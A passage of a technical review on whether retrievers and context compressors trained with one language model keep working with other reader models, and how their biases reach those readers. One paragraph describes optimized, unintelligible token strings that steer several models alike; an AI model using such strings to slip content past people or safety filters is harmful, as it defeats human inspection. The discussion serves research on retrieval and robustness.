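|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Top twenty retrieved | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Human-chosen | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Human-chosen, only those useful to this reader | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| All candidates useful to this reader | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

Every model did best with the passages useful to it, which beat the human-chosen passages by 8.6 to 11.3 points. Models generally did worse with passages useful to another model than with the human-chosen ones.

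A model is almost certain to do best with its own useful passages, because they were listed as useful only if the model succeeded with them. If a question has only one useful passage, the final test practically repeats the trial that selected it, since Zhang and colleagues had turned off random variation in the models' output. The selection also requires knowing the correct answer, which a retriever in actual use does not. The scores of around 80% are therefore an upper limit for passage selection, and are weak evidence of how much a trained retriever could gain from tailoring. In the programming tests of Li and colleagues, which used trained selectors, tailoring added only 0.7 to 2.5 points, although those selectors chose worked examples instead of factual passages.

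The fourth row of the table is more informative than the last. For this row, Zhang and colleagues only removed some of the human-chosen passages and gave the reader nothing new. Accuracy still rose by 4.9 to 6.7 points, more than half of the full advantage over human-chosen passages, so some of those passages were evidently doing harm. Part of the harm was on questions the models could already answer, where the human-chosen passages sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

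Whether a model does better with its own useful passages or with human-chosen ones also depends on what the retriever has found. On the MS MARCO questions, Qwen3-32B scored 70.7% with the human-chosen passages and 70.0% with its own useful passages from the top twenty results. It scored higher with its own only when the candidates also included the human-chosen passages.

### How differences in knowledge look like differences in reading

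Under this definition, the list of useful passages is empty for any question the source model can already answer. Another model given that list gets no help with the question, even if it needs some.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two models, A and B, each answer 100 questions. Every question has a passage that contains the answer, and both models always answer correctly when given that passage. From training, A knows 40 of the answers and B knows 30, including 20 that both know. B scores 100% with its own useful passages, since it knows 30 answers and has passages for the other 70. It also scores 100% with human-chosen passages. With A's useful passages it scores only 80%, because A has none for the 40 questions it knows, and B knows just 20 of those. A's passages therefore look unsuitable for B, although the same passages would help both models on any question that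 neither can answer from training.

Zhang and colleagues leave out questions with empty passage lists when they score methods for selecting passages, but their results suggest that they kept these questions when they tested models on each other's passages. On Natural Questions, each model scored lower with another model's passages the more accurate that other model was without any. Llama was the most accurate without passages, for example, and the Qwen models scored lowest with the passages from Llama. Empty lists would produce this pattern, because a model that knows more answers supplies passages for fewer questions.

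The models differ enough in what they know to affect which passages they find useful. Llama answered 36.2% of the Natural Questions unaided and Qwen3-8B answered 24.7%, so Llama could answer at least 11.5% of the questions that Qwen3-8B could not. Llama's list of useful passages is empty for all of those questions. Human annotators marked passages without regard to what any model knew, which helps to explain why their choices came second for every reader.

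The number of useful passages supports the same conclusion. A passage can only count as useful if the model fails the question unaided, so a model that fails more questions can have a higher average without being better at using passages. On Natural Questions, Llama had 1.92 useful passages per question on average and Qwen3-8B had 2.28. Dividing each average by the share of questions that the model failed unaided gives the following numbers of useful passages per failed question.

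| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

On the first two sets of questions, the three smaller models have almost identical counts, so the original difference between Llama and Qwen3-8B comes from knowledge. This calculation assumes that the published averages cover all questions, including those with empty lists. Similar counts do not prove that the models found the same passages useful, and each model failed a somewhat different set of questions. Still, there is little sign that any of the three made better use of the available text than the others.

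The MS MARCO results are better evidence that the models differ in how they use passages. All four models had similar scores without passages, between 17.5% and 20.8%, yet Llama's passages again helped the Qwen models least. Llama also had the fewest useful passages per failed question, so it probably failed to use some passages that the Qwen models could use. Differences in knowledge may still play a part, because models with similar scores may have answered different questions correctly.

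Zhang and colleagues also found that the lists of useful passages overlapped more among the Qwen models than between Qwen and Llama. This agrees with the high overlap among Flan-T5 models. Models from one family tend to be trained on similar data, so they probably share both gaps in knowledge and ways of using passages, and the comparison cannot separate these two causes. Limiting the exchange to questions that neither model can answer without passages would remove most of the effect of knowledge.

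### Easier text and useful text

Only about half of the human-chosen passages for Natural Questions and MS MARCO were useful to a given model. This is partly because the definition of "useful" excludes every passage for a question the model can already answer. To explain the rest, Zhang and colleagues measured how easily each model could predict the text of the human-chosen passages, using perplexity (lower means easier).

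A model's perplexity was lower on passages that were useful to it than on other passages, most clearly on Natural Questions. The same was true when the question and passage were combined. Within the Qwen family, stronger models had lower perplexity throughout, and when given human-chosen passages, they also correctly answered more of the questions they had failed. Zhang and colleagues infer that, to be useful, a passage must be easy for the model to process as well as informative.

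Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain why the passages that were not useful had higher perplexity than the useful ones. They include passages for questions the model could already answer, and text on familiar subjects should be easier to predict, which would lower their perplexity.

However, the analysis does not show that readability differs between models. An oddly formatted table or a passage full of rare names may be hard for all four, in which case a retriever trained with one model to avoid such text would help the others too. Showing a difference would require finding passages that are easy for Llama and hard for Qwen, and checking that they help Llama more. Retrievers themselves tend to rank low-perplexity text higher, which can favour machine-written documents.

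### Can a model pick out the passages it needs?

Zhang and colleagues used the lists of useful passages as the ground truth for a benchmark, SpecUBench, which tests whether a method can find the passages useful to a particular model without knowing the correct answer to the question. It covers six datasets, including HotpotQA and FEVER, a collection of claims to verify. For each question, the method chooses from the top twenty retrieved passages. Because each passage is judged separately, one that helps only in combination with another does not count as useful, which is a drawback for questions that require several facts.

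In the most successful selection method, the model drafts an answer from the twenty passages, then rereads them and lists the useful ones. Under the instructions, a passage is useful only if it helps with the answer and contains information that is new to the model. The models' best overall F1 scores were between 50 and 54 out of 100.

The models selected far too many passages and mostly failed to apply the requirement that a passage add new information. On Natural Questions, Llama kept 7.5 passages per question when at least one was useful to it and 6.8 when none was. Zhang and colleagues then explicitly told the models to reject every passage if they could answer unaided. After that, when no passage was useful, Llama's number rose from 6.8 to 8.0 and Qwen3-32B's fell only from 3.9 to 3.8.

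When the models exchanged these selections, the results were nearly the opposite of those in the first exchange. The selections worked well for other models. Weaker models often did better with a stronger model's choices than with their own, though there were exceptions on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

Choosing passages this way mainly requires identifying which ones contain a credible answer, so a stronger model should do it better for any reader model. The selecting model still picks passages when it can answer the question without them, which leaves something for a reader that can't. Because the method finds passages that are useful in general, its selections are easy to share between models, but it doesn't account for gaps in a particular reader's knowledge.

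SpecUBench also gives a reason to be cautious about the agreement among Flan-T5 models, because Yu and colleagues measured it through attention. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave them while answering, and scored the rankings by NDCG@5, which is higher when useful passages are near the top of the first five. Ranking by attention did worse than keeping the retriever's original order, scoring 38.2 out of 100 against 52.3 for Llama and 44.5 against 52.1 for Qwen3-8B.

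Likelihood, the kind of signal Shi and colleagues used to train REPLUG, scored 61.3 and 63.8, even though it had to rely on a draft answer instead of the correct one. Llama and Qwen3 process retrieved documents differently from Flan-T5, so Flan-T5's attention may be a better guide than theirs. But models can attend to the same text even when it isn't what helps them answer.

### What a retriever can share between readers

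*Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, distinguishes "LLM-agnostic" utility, a passage's value to any model, from "LLM-specific" utility, which depends on the model reading it. The two studies measured different kinds of utility. If two models attend closely to the same passages, their overlap could be 100% by the measure Yu and colleagues used. But if only one of those models lacks the answer, the passages are useful only to that model under the definition Zhang and colleagues used.

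A retriever can learn which passages are likely to contain an answer and which styles of writing models handle well, and there is reason to expect both to carry over to other models, at least in part. It also learns some things about the type of task it is trained on. Yu and colleagues trained versions of their retriever on different tasks and tested them with the same reader, Flan-T5 Base. On a test of filling in missing facts about people and things, the version trained on that kind of task scored 77.2, and the version trained on MS MARCO questions scored 75.1. On MMLU, the MS MARCO version scored higher, at 44.8% to 44.1%.

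A retriever can also adapt to typical gaps in the source model's knowledge, for example by favouring passages about the subjects on which that model most often fails. These preferences are the least likely to suit a new model, because the retriever cannot tell from the query or the documents what the new model knows.

Even a retriever trained for its reader could not achieve the full advantage that Zhang and colleagues measured, because more than half of it came from withholding passages, and an ordinary retriever always passes on its top few results. The reader or a component between the two has to decide when to use no passages. For example, the summarizer of Xu and colleagues can return an empty text. The models in SpecUBench were poor at deciding this themselves.

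The number of documents is easier to adjust, because a developer can change it for each new reader without retraining the retriever. Yu and colleagues found that larger models generally benefited more from additional documents on MMLU, but that three documents were best on PopQA for every model they tried.

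## Do context compressors keep working when the model behind them changes?

Text compressors usually keep working when the reader model changes. In many published tests, new readers answered about as well from the shortened text as from the full text, and some answered better. But they did much worse on some tasks, and few tests show how much a compressor gained from training with a particular model. A vector compressor won't work with a new reader until someone trains a connection between the two.

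Retained gain is a poor measure here because developers use compressors mainly to save tokens. Compression may raise a source model's accuracy by a fraction of a point or lower it slightly, and dividing by such a small change gives unstable ratios. A more informative measure compares a reader's score on the compressed text with its scores on the full text and on a generic compressor's output.

### Training a compressor to drop tokens

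Jung and Kim built their compressor, PCRL, by adding a classifier to DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, and training only the classifier. PCRL processes the whole prompt at once and assigns each token a probability of being kept. During training, it uses these probabilities to sample which tokens to keep. It always keeps labels such as "Instruction:".

For each pattern, a measure called ROUGE-L compares the source model's responses to the full prompt *p* and the shortened prompt *p′*, limited to 30 tokens each, by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The reward is

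$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - |p'|/|p| & \text{if ROUGE-L} \ge \tau \\ -\lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where |*p*| is the number of tokens in the prompt. A pattern that deletes 30% of the tokens earns 0.3 if the responses stay similar enough, and incurs the penalty λ if they don't. Extra similarity above the threshold τ earns nothing, so it pays to keep deleting until the response changes.

Every successful pattern has a positive reward, even one that deletes almost nothing. Jung and Kim therefore subtract the reward of the pattern to which PCRL currently assigns the highest probability. Suppose that pattern deletes 20% of the tokens and leaves the response similar. A successful sampled pattern then scores +0.1 if it deletes 30%, and training makes it more likely, but it scores −0.1 and becomes less likely if it deletes only 10%.

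On the training prompts, PCRL dropped "a" 98% of the time and "the" 84% of the time, and it nearly always shortened "Identify" to "Ident". It seldom removed the material that an instruction applied to, such as a list of names to compare. These deletions should work well with other models, since almost any language model can do without articles, but they save only about a quarter of the tokens.

### Four new readers

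Jung and Kim trained one version of PCRL with GPT2-XL and another with FLAN-T5-XL, then tested both with four other models on 2,252 prompts. Each model responded to the full prompt and the compressed one, and ChatGPT picked the better response. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which it picked the response to the compressed prompt. Each comparison is between two responses from the same model, so 50% means no visible loss from compression, but a weak model can reach 50% with two equally bad responses.

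| Reader | PCRL trained with GPT2-XL | PCRL trained with FLAN-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 48.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.8 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (11B) | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Falcon (7B) | 43.7 | 42.2 |
| Tokens removed | about 22% | about 27% |

(The first row averages the published results for three groups of prompts, weighted by size.)

GPT-3.5 lost almost no performance. Jung and Kim suggest that more powerful models may depend less on redundant words. They single out FLAN-T5-XXL as the weak case, although Falcon scored slightly lower. The compressor trained with FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model from the same family, worked better with LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 than with FLAN-T5-XXL. Jung and Kim think the extra instruction training they gave FLAN-T5-XL may have made it less similar to FLAN-T5-XXL.

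The version trained with GPT2-XL did better with every reader, but it also deleted less, so the source model may not be the reason. With GPT2-XL as the reader, an untrained method that deletes predictable words had an average win rate of about 42% at a similar length, roughly six points below PCRL. The test of new readers did not include a generic compressor like this, so we don't know how much of that advantage PCRL keeps with them.

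### Summaries, selected tokens and borrowed examples

Chuang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Compress Prompt in Natural Language Formats*, trained Vicuna-7B to rewrite long prompts as short summaries. They computed the reward using a frozen copy of the same model, which processed a question once after the summary and once after the full prompt. Training favoured summaries that left the frozen model in a similar internal state both times. They cut off any text beyond the length limit before computing the reward, so a summary could not score well by running long.

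The summaries were then tested with three other models. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved maths problems, which the compressor shortened from 751 tokens to 231. Claude 2 solved 85.6% of new problems with the full examples, 84.9% with the summary and 52.7% with no examples, so the summary kept 98% of the examples' benefit. For PaLM, a Google model, the corresponding scores were 62.8%, 59.5% and 56.8%, so the summary kept only 45%. The same eight examples were used for every new problem, so both results are based on a single summary.

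In *Selection-p*, Chung, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B to select tokens by making it predict ordinary text from only the tokens it had kept. They cut sets of worked examples to a tenth of their length and measured average accuracy on nine classification tasks. Compression lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 67.4% when LLaMA-2-7B did the tasks, and from 70.3% to 68.0% when LLaMA-2-13B did them.

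These average losses are small, but scores on some individual tasks changed a lot. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy at telling opinions from factual statements fell from 91.6% to 69.3%, while its accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to rose from 46.9% to 65.4%. The smaller model's scores on both tasks moved in the same directions, so the compressor's strengths and weaknesses carried over along with its average performance.

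Performance fell more with commercial models. When they sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, compressing the text to a third of its original length lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.2% to 62.9% and Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 73.3% to 58.9%. Chung and colleagues compressed less here because stronger compression made these models more likely to stray from the instructions. They give no score for LLaMA-2-7B under the same conditions, so the loss may come from the harder task rather than the change of model. GPT-3.5 did worse with LLMLingua-2, scoring 55.7%, even though Pan and colleagues trained that compressor on deletions made by GPT-4, which is also an OpenAI model.

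An early experiment in *Style-Compress* (Pu, He and Wan, 2024) gives a tailoring gap. LLaMA-2-7B wrote several short versions of a text in different styles, and a second model tried to reconstruct the original from each. The versions that produced the best reconstructions became examples for the compressor to imitate. Pu and colleagues repeated this with different models doing the reconstruction, then swapped the results between those models.

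LLaMA-2-13B reconstructed texts with a ROUGE-L score of 0.240 when it used examples it had chosen itself, 0.306 with examples chosen by LLaMA-2-7B, and 0.297 with examples chosen by GPT-3.5. Its tailoring gap is therefore negative, meaning that it did better with the other models' examples than with its own. GPT-3.5 did better with its own examples, scoring 0.328 with them and 0.262 with LLaMA-2-13B's.

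Pu and colleagues describe this as good transfer from small models to larger ones in the same family, with mixed results across families. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that LLaMA-2-13B gave poor feedback. Its choices produced the worst results for all three models that used them, including LLaMA-2-13B itself. If so, the quality of the source model's feedback mattered more than how similar that model was to the target. The comparison covers only text reconstruction, and each set of examples came from ten texts.

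### The same sentences for Gemma and Llama

More recent experiments with EffComp, a pipeline by Tungsununtham and colleagues, allow a closer comparison. EffComp narrows thirty retrieved passages to ten and then to a few sentences. Its reranker is an off-the-shelf model, while its sentence selector was trained using Gemma-2-9B's answers to HotpotQA questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly when given the same text at each stage.

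| Question set | Gemma: 30 passages | Gemma: 10 passages | Gemma: selected sentences | Llama: 30 passages | Llama: 10 passages | Llama: selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 24.9 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Natural Questions | 30.1 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

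The selected sentences were 14 to 50 times shorter than the thirty passages. On HotpotQA, the whole system added 1.7 points for Gemma and 6.4 for Llama, a retained gain (Llama's gain as a percentage of Gemma's) of 376%. The percentage is this high mostly because Llama did so badly with thirty passages. The reranker, which was trained without any signal from Gemma, accounted for 4.7 of Llama's 6.4 points.

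The effect of the trained selector is the change in score when the model reads only the selected sentences instead of ten passages. Llama gained 0.8 to 1.7 points on every question set. Gemma gained about a point on the first two sets and lost about half a point on the others. The selector was trained on Gemma's answers, but it was about as useful to Llama as to Gemma and shortened the text just as much for both.

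A developer who tested only one of these readers could still be wrong about the other. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires combining facts from several documents, the full system raised Llama's accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered Gemma's by 4.1. The best configuration also differed on HotpotQA, where Gemma did better when the selector worked on all thirty passages without the reranker (37.4%), while Llama did better with the reranker.

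Tungsununtham and colleagues then tested two commercial models on 500 HotpotQA questions. EffComp raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 28.0% to 45.0% but left GPT-4o mini's almost unchanged, going from 35.8% to 35.0%. Every other compressor also raised Sonnet's accuracy, including several that had never used Gemma's feedback. One of these, LongLLMLingua, reached 43.6%, though its compressed text was more than eight times as long as EffComp's.

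In another experiment, they gave readers six passages from a stronger retriever, with and without the sentence selector. The selector made the text eight times shorter but barely changed accuracy, which went from 43.4% to 43.0% for Sonnet and from 32.6% to 32.9% for Gemma. Sonnet was already doing well with six good passages, so its large gain in the earlier experiment probably came from no longer receiving thirty. Its low starting score there may also be partly due to the marking, which accepts an answer only if it contains the reference wording.

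Tungsununtham and colleagues suggest that EffComp transfers because Gemma helped filter its training questions down to those that can be answered only with the retrieved text. This is plausible, since a selector trained on such questions learns what evidence looks like. But their comparison includes no selector trained against Llama or Claude, so it does not measure a tailoring gap.

### A compressor trained without a reader

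A compressor can also learn without any reader's feedback. Do, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EnComp*, trained theirs on HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. EnComp first learns to estimate whether a passage can answer a question. Call this estimate *z*(*q*, *P*) for question *q* and passage *P*. The value of a sentence *sᵢ* is the drop in the estimate when that sentence disappears:

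$$\Delta_i = z(q, P) - z(q, P \setminus \{s_i\})$$

If removing the sentence about Fleming's mould lowers the estimate from 2 to −1, that sentence has a value of 3. The sentence about his schooling has a value of 0 if removing it leaves the estimate at 2. Training also pushes the values of the marked sentences above those of the unmarked ones. After training, EnComp predicts all the values in one pass, without removing any sentences.

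Do and colleagues compared EnComp with AttnComp, a compressor built from Llama-3.1-8B that uses attention to select text. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, with twenty retrieved passages as input.

| Reader | HotpotQA: full text | HotpotQA: EnComp | HotpotQA: AttnComp | 2Wiki: full text | 2Wiki: EnComp | 2Wiki: AttnComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.1 | 33.2 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 22.6 |
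| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.2 | 38.1 | 37.9 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 46.8 | 47.4 | not given | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | not given | 44.2 | 43.7 | not given | 44.6 | 44.6 |

EnComp kept 12% to 14% of the text on these two question sets. Over five sets, it raised the smaller Llama's accuracy by an average of 0.3 points and lowered the larger one's by 0.4. A compressor can therefore work well with several readers without having learned from any of them. The results for Gemini and GPT-5 mini show how the compressors rank, but they don't include full-text scores, so it is unclear whether compression lowered these models' accuracy.

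AttnComp did not benefit from a reader that matched the model inside it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the matching reader, it did worse than EnComp on both question sets, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it also did worse than giving the reader the full text. Its best results relative to EnComp came with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company.

EnComp and AttnComp scored highest with both commercial readers, Gemini and GPT-5 mini, but the order of the weaker compressors changed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with Gemini, three compressors that write summaries scored 45.5% to 47.8%, ahead of two that only delete text, which scored about 42.5%. With GPT-5 mini, the three that write summaries scored 34.4% to 35.8%, behind the two that delete text, at about 37%. A developer moving from Gemini to GPT-5 mini might therefore get better results by also changing the type of compressor.

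A smaller adjustment may often be enough. EnComp drops any passage or sentence whose score falls below a threshold, and Do and colleagues note that these thresholds may need light calibration for a new reader. Calibrating them requires some test questions but no retraining.

Most of this evidence concerns English questions with short answers, and compressors have failed in other languages and on instructions for agents. Even switching the task to summarization can hurt results. When Tungsununtham and colleagues used EffComp to cut long government reports to a twelfth of their length, the ROUGE-L score of the resulting summaries fell from 18.8 to 16.9 out of 100.

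### Summaries of what a user prefers

In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model compresses a user's stated traits, past conversations or rated answers into a short written summary of preferences. A second model, the generator, receives this summary with each request and writes the response. The system can make the summary once and reuse it for many requests.

The training data are pairs of responses to a request *x*, where the user preferred one response, *y_c*, to the other, *y_r*. A good summary *z* should make the generator more inclined towards the preferred response. Chen and colleagues measure this with the loss

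$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the generator's probability for a response given the summary, π_ref is a fixed reference model's probability without it, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. A summary that changes neither probability gives a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.5, a summary that raises the first logarithm by 1 and lowers the second by 1 gives a loss of 0.31. The summarizer samples several summaries for each user, and reinforcement learning favours those with the lowest loss.

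Another penalty keeps the summarizer's wording close to that of the model it started from. The summaries became shorter during training, although the objective did not reward brevity. Chen and colleagues suggest that this penalty gave the summarizer little incentive to keep details that did not help predict the user's choices.

In one study, a compressor's summaries generally transferred well to a varied set of generators not used in training, including commercial models available only through an API. On four personalization benchmarks, the method generally improved responses and cut the added context by up to a factor of ten.

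Preference summaries have an advantage over retrieved passages when the generator changes, because a new user's tastes aren't in any model's training data and every generator needs the information. The reward also comes from users' choices, whereas PCRL's reward treats the source model's output as correct. The source generator can still influence the summaries, because a summary is rewarded only for preferences that this generator can use.

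### Why vectors do not carry over

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table, and its layers then transform these vectors into a prediction. Every model does this with its own tokens and its own table, so a compressor that outputs text needs no information about the internal workings of the model that reads that text.

Many vector compressors bypass the table and insert their own vectors where the token vectors would go. During training, the reader tries to answer from these vectors, and the error passes back through the reader's layers to show how each number in the vectors should change. The vectors gradually come to represent the document in a form that those particular layers can use.

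With another reader, the vectors may be the wrong length. LLaMA-2-7B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, while LLaMA-2-13B uses 5,120. Even if the lengths match, the numbers mean different things in different readers. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, one reader represents penicillin as (1, 0) and Fleming as (0, 1), and another does the reverse. A compressed vector of (0.9, 0.1) then means mostly penicillin in the first reader and mostly Fleming in the second.

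The same point holds for full-sized models. Let *e* be a token's vector and *W* a weight matrix that acts on it. Create a second model by reordering the numbers in every vector with a matrix *P*, and adjust the weights to match:

$$e' = Pe, \qquad W' = WP^{-1}, \qquad W'e' = WP^{-1}Pe = We$$

With the same adjustment throughout the network, the two models respond identically to every text. But a compressed vector *c* made for the first model enters the second without the reordering. The second model computes *WP*⁻¹*c*, which generally differs from *Wc*, so the two models can respond differently to the same vector. Models from separate training runs differ by far more than a reordering, in both their weights and their internal representations.

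To use a compressor with a new reader, a developer can either retrain the compressor with that reader or train an adapter that converts the old vectors into ones the new reader can use, like the bridge in *LatComm*. *LatentPress* likewise matches the module that writes the vectors to the reader that receives them. Both approaches normally require access to the new reader's internals, and a developer can't insert vectors through a commercial interface that accepts only text. If the new reader is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the old one, the old vectors may still work because both models started from the same weights.

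The need for retraining limits even simple comparisons. Chung and colleagues tested a vector compressor, AutoCompressor, with LLaMA-2-7B, but had no result for it with LLaMA-2-13B because it would have needed retraining. When a developer trains an adapter, a good score shows that the compressor and adapter work together, but it is weak evidence that the compressor's original training carried over, because the adapter may have learned much of what the new reader needed.

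Vector compressors have this dependence, but they can be fast. With LLaMA-2-7B, AutoCompressor took 23 seconds on a test that took 56 seconds with text compressed to a tenth of its length. Its average accuracy over the nine classification tasks was lower (64.7% against 67.4% for the selected tokens), but it was much better at sorting news stories by topic (80.9% against 66.8%). Chuang and colleagues found a wider gap on the maths problems, where AutoCompressor scored 3.8% and their written summaries scored 19.7%. Both comparisons come from developers of text compressors and use a vector compressor from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the best current ones.

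Do and colleagues suggest using vectors for a fixed collection that a developer can compress in advance, if the developer can also adapt the reader. They suggest text when the reader may change or people need to inspect what the reader received.

### Text that people cannot read

People can inspect a text compressor's output, but it may still be inaccurate or unintelligible. In one example from Tungsununtham and colleagues, the retrieved text describes Ben Stein's part in *The Mask*, a 1994 film directed by Charles Russell. A summarizing compressor wrote a clear sentence that instead placed Stein in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the reader model then named the wrong director. Any other reader model would have received the same false statement.

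Automatic checks for such errors are unreliable. Tungsununtham and colleagues used three language models to check whether compressed texts agreed with the originals. EffComp only copies sentences, so contradictions should be rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged them in 2.6% of cases, but GPT-4.1 nano flagged them in 38%.

Compressed text can also look like nonsense and still work. Jung and Kim left grammar out of their reward because earlier research had found that effective prompts are often gibberish. The output of their compressor, PCRL, is still fairly easy to follow because PCRL can only delete tokens. Pu and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2-7B to write unreadable compressions with mixed languages, abbreviations and emojis. When these were used as worked examples for maths problems, accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 14.5% for compressions written to be readable. The difference is small enough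 to be due to chance, and the model given the examples may not have been using them.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It describes a search for strings of tokens that would make a model respond much as it did to an ordinary prompt. The optimized strings were unintelligible to people, yet they often worked on other models too. Those models were therefore responding to something other than ordinary meaning, and it was not specific to the model used in the search.

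A compressor that writes its own text and learns only from a reader's success could arrive at similar strings. The penalty that Chen and colleagues placed on unusual wording makes this less likely, and a compressor that only deletes text has less freedom to do it. A compressor that did so could still pass a test with several new readers, because the test measures their answers, not whether a person could recover the original meaning from the compressed text. Odd text can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reader's abilities, as when some of the token fragments that Chung and colleagues sent to Gemini triggered its safety filter.

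## Do a component's biases reach every model it serves?

A component's biases reach every reader, but they do not always change the answers. Researchers have measured at least four biases: a preference for machine-written text, a lean towards one gender or political side, poor handling of languages other than English, and a tendency to drop rules from an agent's instructions. When they also ran readers, the bias changed most readers' answers, though by very different amounts. In one experiment, the same retriever made some readers' answers more balanced and another's less balanced.

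### Preference for machine-written text

When a collection holds both a human-written and a language-model-written version of a passage, many retrievers rank the model's version higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this preference in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions of much the same meaning. They did not run any reader models, so the study measures only which passages the retrievers deliver.

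Their score depends on who wrote the top five results. A result at rank *i* has the weight *wᵢ* = 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so the first result counts 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. The score is the human-written share of the total weight minus the machine-written share:

$$\Delta\text{NDSR@5} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{human}} w_i - \sum_{i \in \text{machine}} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}$$

The score runs from −1, when a language model wrote all five results, to 1, when people wrote all five. If the machine-written results are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, the score is −0.31.

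Five of the retrievers were trained on relevance labels, which pair queries with the passages that answer them. All five scored below zero on all 14 datasets, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without labels gave mixed results. On a dataset of climate claims, for example, the label-trained ANCE scored −0.31 and BCE, a general-purpose model, scored 0.64.

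These groups differ in more than their use of labels, so Huang and colleagues took three retrievers trained without labels and fine-tuned each on the labelled queries of MS MARCO.

| Retriever | MS MARCO, before | MS MARCO, after | Average of 14 datasets, before | Average of 14 datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.280 | 0.012 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5, unsupervised | 0.094 | −0.044 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
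| SimCSE | 0.384 | −0.053 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

On average, all three moved towards machine-written text. The shift went the other way in 8 of the 42 comparisons, although Huang and colleagues call it consistent. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning almost removed Contriever's strong preference for machine-written text (from −0.273 to −0.004).

The retrievers' preference for machine-written text seems to come from the labelled passages. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection, and their words are slightly more specific. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat features like these as signs of relevance will also favour machine-written text. The two features explain little by themselves, since their correlations with the retrievers' scores never exceeded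 0.033 in absolute value.

Changing the negative examples gave stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues trained one retriever with negatives that were relevant to other queries, and so should read much like the positives. It scored −0.023 on average, compared with −0.109 for a retriever trained with negatives mined from the whole collection. But the first retriever was worse at finding relevant passages.

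None of this training used a reader's feedback, so a developer cannot avoid the bias by choosing a different source model. One version of AAR, the retriever that Yu and colleagues trained on Flan-T5's attention, started from ANCE and probably inherited its bias. Training on a reader's feedback could also strengthen the bias, because the passages that helped the readers in Zhang and colleagues' tests were also easier for those readers to predict.

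*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tracks retrievers' preference for LLM-generated text through the stages of training. It lists other shortcuts that earlier researchers found in retrievers, including preferences for certain passage lengths and for formal writing.

A retriever's preference for machine-written text has a less predictable effect on answers. A reader model will probably give the same answer from two passages with the same meaning. The preference could harm answers when a fluent machine-written passage contains an error and pushes an accurate human-written one out of the top results, but measuring how often that happens would require running reader models.

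### Gender and political leanings

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured social bias in both the documents given to six readers and the readers' answers. Some questions asked for a well-known person, such as a famous athlete, and had both male and female correct answers. Others asked the reader to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. They scored each document or answer −1 if it was male or liberal and 1 if it was female or conservative, then averaged the scores.

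The retriever, GTE-base, gave each reader one document per question. Its political score was −0.43, so its documents leaned liberal. The table gives the political scores of the readers' answers.

| Reader | Without a document | With the retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |
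| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The Llama and Mistral models leaned further left than the documents did, so retrieval made their answers more balanced. Gemma 2 9B started closer to the centre and moved left, while the larger Gemma hardly moved.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the retriever into many versions with different leanings and connected 20 versions for each type of bias to every reader. The answers changed roughly in a straight line:

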